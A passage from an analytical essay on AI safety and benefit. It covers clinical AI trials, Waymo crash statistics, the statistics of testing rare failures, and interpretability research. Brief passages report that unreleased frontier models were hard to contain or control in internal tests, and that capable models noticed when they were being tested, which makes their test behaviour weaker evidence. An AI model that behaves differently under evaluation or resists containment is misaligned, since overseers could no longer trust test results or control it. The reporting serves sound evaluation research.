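Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on Axios's conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many staff no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how widespread the concern is or which test results it is based on. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety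 requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

One option under debate was to keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the summer's incidents, which happened during testing, support this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was already using heavily inside the company and had no plans to release. A regulator that examines an AI system only before it goes on sale, as with a drug, might therefore be too late.

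Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in September for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety. An AI researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but their request implies that the tools did not yet exist.

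### Medical AI without general abilities

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that delay would mean more deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This argument holds only if disaster is close to certain. At a 10% risk, a dying patient who thinks only of herself might reasonably want to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or has asked the families.

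For those who are ill now, they recommend ordinary medical research, narrowly focused AI, and preserving people's brains after death in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so that suggestion offers far less than the other two. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates*, would also keep narrow AI while choosing not to build superhuman general-purpose systems.

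In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, considers how far narrow AI could go. A weak AI would first extract the facts from medical papers into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, leaving out programming, human psychology and anything about the people who wrote the papers. They would stop at the first warning sign, instead of adjusting the system until the sign disappeared. MIRI thinks this might possibly yield cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any warning appeared.

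MIRI would still rather not try to build a narrow medical AI, and it says it would trust at most about ten people to run the project. Medical facts depend on the wider world, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually learn to reason about other things too. A narrow system is therefore safe partly because it is limited, and nobody knows how much medicine it could discover before it stopped being narrow.

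Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would model the whole world but have no goal of changing it. Given a question and some context, it would estimate the probability that an answer is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how it would be trained. If a manufacturer reported that its new drug halves deaths from stroke, the training data would record that the manufacturer made this claim on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate whether the claim is true. Developers would never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers, so it would have no incentive to influence what they do. Researchers could use its probabilities to choose hypotheses and design experiments. A separate check would withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm was too high.

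Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. This result is closer to an alignment guarantee than good test results are, but it holds only if the assumptions do. The paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that separates claims from facts.

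The proof also does not cover two dangers that matter in medicine. The first is mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A Scientist AI could still recommend a useless drug, and doctors would need trials to find out. The second is misuse. Someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal and carrying out the answers.

### Whether the alternatives would deliver less, or later

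General agents could be more useful than narrow tools for the same reasons that they are more dangerous. After a promising molecule is found, someone must still design the trials, manufacture the drug and get it to patients. A system that could help with all of this would need broad knowledge and the ability to act. General models have also produced research that no medical tool could. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's general-purpose model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

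But mathematicians can check a proof without waiting to see what happens to anyone. *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, from the AI publication Transformer, points out that AI could learn to predict protein structures because biologists had already collected the data. No comparable collection exists for cancer, and researchers can gather much of the evidence only as fast as people age. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, doubts that superintelligence could cure cancer in the way AI executives describe. If she is right, patients would lose less by waiting for general AI than those executives suggest.

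Scientist AI may also arrive late. Bengio says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build it, but it lacks time and people. In the short term, he and his colleagues would adapt an existing model to screen the actions of other companies' agents. They say such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that are moving as fast as they can.

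The earlier calculation can also account for a safer alternative. Suppose the general system would save 10,000 lives a year for 20 years, or 200,000 in all. A narrow system would arrive five years later and save 6,000 a year for the remaining 15, or 90,000. The general system would therefore save 110,000 more lives. If an accident with it would kill a billion people, those extra lives justify using it only if the risk of an accident is below about 1 in 9,000 over the 20 years, or roughly 1 in 180,000 a year. The limit was 1 in 100,000 a year when the only alternative was nothing, so even a slower and less effective alternative makes the dangerous system harder to justify.

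## Whether the systems save lives in use

The figure of 10,000 lives a year in that calculation is hypothetical. Once a system is in hospitals or on the road, researchers can try to count how many lives it saves. To do this, they have to compare people who had the system with similar people who did not, and count deaths and illness rather than correct predictions.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine studies, published by the end of May 2026, in which clinicians received AI advice while they were still treating the patient. Six of the studies were randomized. Care usually became faster or more thorough. For example, patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomized.

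### Two alerts that reduced deaths

That trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested a system that reads electrocardiograms. It included 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. When the system predicted that a patient in the alert group was at high risk of dying, it sent the doctor a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one death averted for every 143 patients in the alert group (1 / (0.043 − 0.036)).

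The trial is good evidence that the alert saves some lives but weak evidence of how many. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups died, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.70 to 0.99. At 0.70, the alert would avert one death for about every 78 patients. At 0.99, it would avert one for about every 2,300.

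Most of the benefit was among patients whose electrocardiograms the system rated as high-risk. This is what one would expect, since doctors received warnings only about those patients, though Taj and colleagues treat it as a reservation about the trial. The result for deaths from heart problems needs more caution. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This drop is much larger than the one in all deaths, and it depends on very few cases, so its confidence interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56.

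Systems of this kind are among the most opaque in medical AI because they are usually neural networks that find patterns in the raw electrical trace. The researchers also do not fully know why deaths fell, although high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. This is therefore close to the case London has in mind. All the patients were in one country, so hospitals elsewhere would need to test the system themselves.

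Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a larger effect from a system that is easier to understand. In a year-long randomized trial with more than 60,000 patients, published in 2025, an alert called CONCERN cut the risk of death by over 35% and shortened the average stay by more than half a day. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, sometimes well before vital signs change. CONCERN turns the frequency and timing of nurses' checks into an hourly risk score.

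Columbia's announcement gives the relative drop in deaths but not the death rates, so the number needed to treat is unknown. A 35% cut would avert one death for every 143 patients if 2% would have died without the alert, but only one for every 571 if 0.5% would have died.

A doctor may not be able to retrace CONCERN's calculation, but she can understand what it responds to and ask the nurse what is wrong. The system would lose information it depends on if nurses came to rely on the score and stopped making extra visits to patients who worried them.

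### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Doctors have also tested opaque AI on healthy people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomized trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and helped radiologists read it. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

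The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are closer to a patient outcome because they include cancers that screening missed and some that grow fast. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. For every seven extra cancers it found, there was about one fewer interval cancer. The other six might otherwise have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat, or might never have made anyone ill. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die. The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse, and gives some reason to hope for fewer deaths.

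### Fewer errors, but not clearly better health

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with about three years of training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. The tool checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing but does not have to follow it.

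*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda.

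A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with the AI (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

These raw figures make the tool look slightly harmful, but the adjusted result points the other way. Chance assigned clinicians to the groups, not patients, so some clinics supplied far more patients to one group. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. A made-up example shows why this matters:

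| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

In this example, AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because more of its patients are at the clinic with sicker people. When Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not show that the tool improves health, but its results are consistent with a modest benefit.

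Several factors likely explain why the large drop in errors did not produce a clear improvement in health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, and only about 2% of treatments failed in each group. Deaths and hospital stays are rarer still, so a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

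Clinicians also often follow the advice only in part or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 284.

Finally, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Physicians in the 2025 study judged errors from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller records could make their care look better without changing it. In the trial, clinicians with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever or to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. A stronger model might give better advice, but patients would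 benefit only if clinicians acted on it.

### Comparisons without randomization

The most impressive results often come from weaker studies. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes how 11 hospitals in New Jersey introduced a commercial alert, the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. If the system caused the whole drop, it averted one death for every 22 high-risk patients, a far larger effect than in the Taiwanese trial.

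However, the patients treated before and after were different people. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement probably arose because the later patients were less ill, and the number needed to treat rises from 22 to about 30. Adjustment also can't correct for unrecorded differences between the patients.

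At the same time, the hospitals trained staff and sent alerts automatically to rapid response teams, which then attended 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". He may be right, but a hospital considering the software needs to know how many lives the training and extra visits would have saved on their own. A randomized trial could give both groups the training and only one of them the alert.

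A South Korean trial had an even weaker design. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,906 admissions in which an AI system warned of a possible cardiac arrest. They compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with patients for whom staff did nothing extra. In the first group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% in the second.

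A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, would count as someone for whom staff did nothing, so a quick response could look protective even if it made no difference. The system had issued an alert for every patient in both groups, so the study compares responding to alerts with ignoring them and cannot show whether a hospital does better with the system than without it. Several authors worked for VUNO, which makes the software.

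Non-randomized studies can be better than this. Taj and colleagues describe one in which 19 American hospitals introduced an alert at different times, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those that didn't yet. The researchers estimated that the alert averted three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. Comparing hospitals over the same period removes the effect of general improvements in care, but the hospitals that adopted the alert first may have differed from the others.

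### An alert that may have caused deaths

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of an automated alert that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. The trial included 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the control group, so the alert made no clear difference overall.

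At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those receiving usual care. If the alert caused the difference, it led to one extra death for every 14 patients in the alert group. Only 765 patients were at these hospitals, so the difference could be due to chance, as results in small subgroups often are. Wilson and colleagues could not establish why it occurred.

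This alert used a fixed rule about the level of creatinine in the blood, not AI. Any doctor could have understood the rule, so opacity did not cause any harm the alert may have done.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Few AI devices have been through a trial like these. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. They could link only three of the 1,059 radiology devices to any registered trial.

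The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues followed links from the FDA's own pages to an American trial registry and ran automated searches for publications, so they could have missed private studies and unregistered trials. Their count also leaves out any trial that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. But even if they missed nine out of ten relevant trials, only about 2% of the devices would have one. An earlier paper, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few randomized trials, with six among 691 devices cleared by 2023.

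Abulibdeh and colleagues did not check whether ordinary medical devices are any better tested than AI ones, and not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. Software that saves a radiologist time can be worth having if it is no less accurate. The lack of trials that measure deaths matters more for systems whose purpose is to prevent them. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals had adopted. In that study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. London's defence of opaque devices applies only to those that have been tested in a trial, and most have not.

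### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Nobody has run a randomized trial of driverless cars, so the evidence comes from comparing crash rates. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported Waymo's own figures in September 2026, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They had about three of these serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

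The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, checked the claim independently in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covered crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles. Driverless car companies had to report even a scraped bumper to the government, whereas people often do not report a crash at all. So the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

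The two sources agree closely on injuries, even though they counted very differently:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Injury crashes counted for Waymo | Any alleged injury | Only crashes that a person would probably report |
| Human crashes | Police reports, plus an estimate of unreported crashes | Police reports only |
| Area used for human drivers | Weighted towards the streets Waymo uses most | Whole urban areas |
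| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Waymo's human benchmark is two and a half times as high as the institute's, partly because it includes unreported crashes and partly because Waymo's cars do much of their driving in busy districts where people crash more. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a sceptic might not trust the company to make them. Even if the sceptic compares the higher rate for Waymo, 0.67, with the lower one for humans, 1.49, which is unfair to Waymo, the company still has 55% fewer injury crashes.

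The institute's figures are less decisive for individual cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on just two crashes. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company published enough mileage data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current system for collecting crash data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

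### Which human drivers to compare them with

Like RAND's 10% rule, both comparisons use the average of all human driving. This is the right benchmark for a city asking whether replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. In its engineering tests, Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

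A robotaxi may also replace a professional driver instead of a typical one, and there are no good public data on crashes by taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, and none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow.

Empty cars further complicate the result. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, which left fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit if the total amount of driving stays the same, but a robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger and a private car does not. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger and has 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, it would have 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 times as many per passenger trip as a private car. That is a 62% reduction, which is still large but smaller than the reduction per mile.

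### Closed lanes on freeways

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and the other followed 11 incidents since the start of October in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but California's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, partly because construction workers were present. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on the problem. It had already issued a recall for much the same fault (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

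The recalls do not undermine Waymo's record on city streets, but that record could not have resolved the regulator's concern. Waymo's benchmark and the institute's both leave out freeways, so neither shows how the cars compare with human drivers there. Injury statistics also reveal dangerous driving only after someone has been hurt. A car that drives into a construction zone 11 times without hitting anyone would add no injuries to the statistics, but the workers would still be right to want it off the road.

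### Whether the cars prevent deaths

Philip Koopman's remark that nobody has enough data on deaths was true of the period the institute studied. Waymo's driverless cars were in no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33) of driving those 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

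By June 2026 there were enough miles for a rough comparison. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Waymo counted about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. The conclusion depends on how many of the three were:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few if the cars were as deadly as human drivers |
|---|---|
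| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 or fewer | 2% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

No fatal crashes, or only one, would be good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent deaths as well as injuries. Three fatal crashes would still be fewer than expected, but luck could easily explain the difference. The human rate is also approximate, because it comes from earlier years and excludes Atlanta, where Waymo has since begun driving. A firmer answer would require a benchmark for fatal crashes alone, matched to the streets Waymo uses, and a separate count of the deaths.

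## What testing can reveal about a system no one understands

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving leave doubt about whether Waymo's cars prevent them. Any test for a rare failure has the same problem. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a system gets through n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n.

A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure. For small p, that chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p and ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If a hospital uses a new alert on 300 patients without a serious mistake, it can rule out a mistake rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. It can't rule out a rate of 1 in 200, because an alert with that rate would still make no serious mistakes in 300 patients about 22% of the time.

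### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that would require them to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Even a very safe fleet might fail the test. Over that distance, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths, and one 80% safer would average 0.6. The safer fleet would have only a 55% chance (e^(−0.6)) of finishing without a death. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

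Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they need much less driving:

| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

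The last row assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the cars were only 5% better, showing that they cause fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock, who assumed a fleet of 100 cars, concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them. Waymo now has thousands of cars, so it could feasibly drive 275 million miles, but 11 billion would still take decades at its 2026 pace.

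The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, and that one failure does not make another more likely. These assumptions are often false in hospitals and on roads.

### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model was made by Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. An outside study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. Its AUC was 0.63, which is substantially worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 of guessing. Outside tests of the same version elsewhere have given AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figure how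 well the model would work on its own patients.

Distribution shift is only part of the explanation. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the 2021 results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. He considered the billing codes Epic used to identify cases too imprecise to be meaningful to patients.

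The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions could score well by reflecting that suspicion. This first version was a logistic regression, but Epic owned the formula. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might have objected, as doctors did to the asthma rule.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

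The model still behaved differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm threshold at 14 points out of 100 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients above these thresholds did not have sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the researchers left out 30% of sepsis patients because those patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one. If they count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the others catches about 42% of all sepsis patients there (0.70 × 0.60).

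Doctors in that study could see the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing doctors the alerts. Its AUC was 0.89 by the same definition. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. Leaving out scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

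The new version is clearly better at predicting sepsis, but neither study measured whether it prevents deaths. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* offers some evidence from one health system. After doctors began to see the scores, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted from earlier patients. That would be one death averted for every 164 patients, a large effect for an alert that concerns only a small minority of them. The study was not randomized and followed the alert for only four months, from August to December, so other changes at the hospitals may explain much of the difference.

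*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, like the sepsis model, generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their results varied widely. Hospitals should therefore run a model silently on local patients first, as Dutta and colleagues did. This delays any benefit by some months, but it exposes no patient to the model's mistakes during the test.

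### What an update does to the evidence

Local retraining helps with distribution shift, but it makes each copy a slightly different model. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model. If they all retrain it, a good result at one organization is evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about another organization's copy.

Driverless cars change more often. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a continuous cycle in which the company finds weak spots in its driving data, retrains its models, checks them in simulation and releases them. Under a strict reading of the 3/n rule, the count of miles restarts at zero with each release. Waymo drives very roughly 380,000 miles a day, so a new version would need about two years without a death to pass the 275-million-mile test,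 and by then Waymo would have released many newer versions.

Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so throwing away the whole earlier record would be too strict, but it is hard to know which parts of the driving have changed. When a programmer edits one rule in ordinary software, other engineers can see what the edit affects. But retraining can change millions of numbers in a network at once, and an improvement in one situation may come with a loss in another. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* says that Tesla's updates often take two steps forward and one step back.

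Simulation is the best remedy so far. A developer can run the old and new versions through the same million situations and look for any that the new one handles worse. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include or found in their data. Waymo says that simulations can oversimplify the unfamiliar situations that cars encounter on real roads, and that nothing replaces driving without a human driver. The old record plus a simulated comparison is good evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about rare events, which cause many of the deaths.

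### Faults that every copy shares

Counting patients or miles can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the sepsis model fails at any hospital that records blood pressure in an unusual format. The failure affects every patient at those hospitals and none elsewhere, so the test's size should be judged by how many hospitals took part.

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits, but at only four health systems. If none of the four had a given fault, the 95% upper limit on the share of health systems that do have it is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take about 60 health systems without the fault, and adding more patients at the original four would not lower it.

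Driverless cars in the same fleet share faults. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in October. The company had already taken them off freeways once for much the same fault, as Walford (2026) noted in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in June. Because every car in the fleet runs much the same software, Waymo would have learned almost nothing about this fault from a million more miles on city streets, but it might have learned a great deal by staging a few dozen lane closures, each arranged differently.

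General-purpose models, unlike cars and ward alerts, may behave differently when they detect a test. In 2026 developers and government testers found that some of the most capable models often considered whether they were being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Looking inside large models

Testers could choose better cases if they knew how a system worked, and they can learn some of this from outside. Mangalam and Kiyono call a model "interrogable" if people can probe it systematically even though they cannot read it. For a sepsis alert, researchers could lower the lactate value in a patient's record and see whether the score changes, or look for what the patients it missed had in common. This costs little, and a hospital can do it with a model it bought, but someone has to think of the right question first.

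Researchers have also begun to trace what happens inside large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme. They then mapped which features led to a given answer, and checked the map by switching features on or off in the real model.

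The researchers traced one case in which the model made up an answer. When they asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Hinton and others had written. The researchers found that features for declining to answer were active by default and that features for familiar names suppressed them. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to do this, although the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model also made up facts about a person it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

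An ordinary test would have counted this as one wrong answer. The explanation also predicts similar errors on names that appeared often in the model's training data but that it learned little about. If the same thing happens with medicines, testers should concentrate on drugs that are widely mentioned but seldom described in detail.

The method was still far from the scan that Amodei hoped for. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model does. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. They could explain some answers after seeing them but could not certify that a model had no dangerous tendency, because the part they could not explain might contain one.

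Amodei's 2025 essay describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was something to find. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on narrower problems where they could measure progress.

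Interpretability research can strengthen the case against a system much more easily than the case for it. Finding one clear fault may be enough to stop a release, but finding none is only mildly reassuring.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones that nobody tested. Take a tiny network that decides whether to raise an alarm from a patient's heart rate, x, and blood pressure, y, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It calculates

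u = max(0, 2x − y), v = max(0, y − x), score = u − v,

and raises the alarm if the score is above 0.9. For a patient with x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, u is 1.1 and v is 0, so the score is 1.1 and the alarm goes off.

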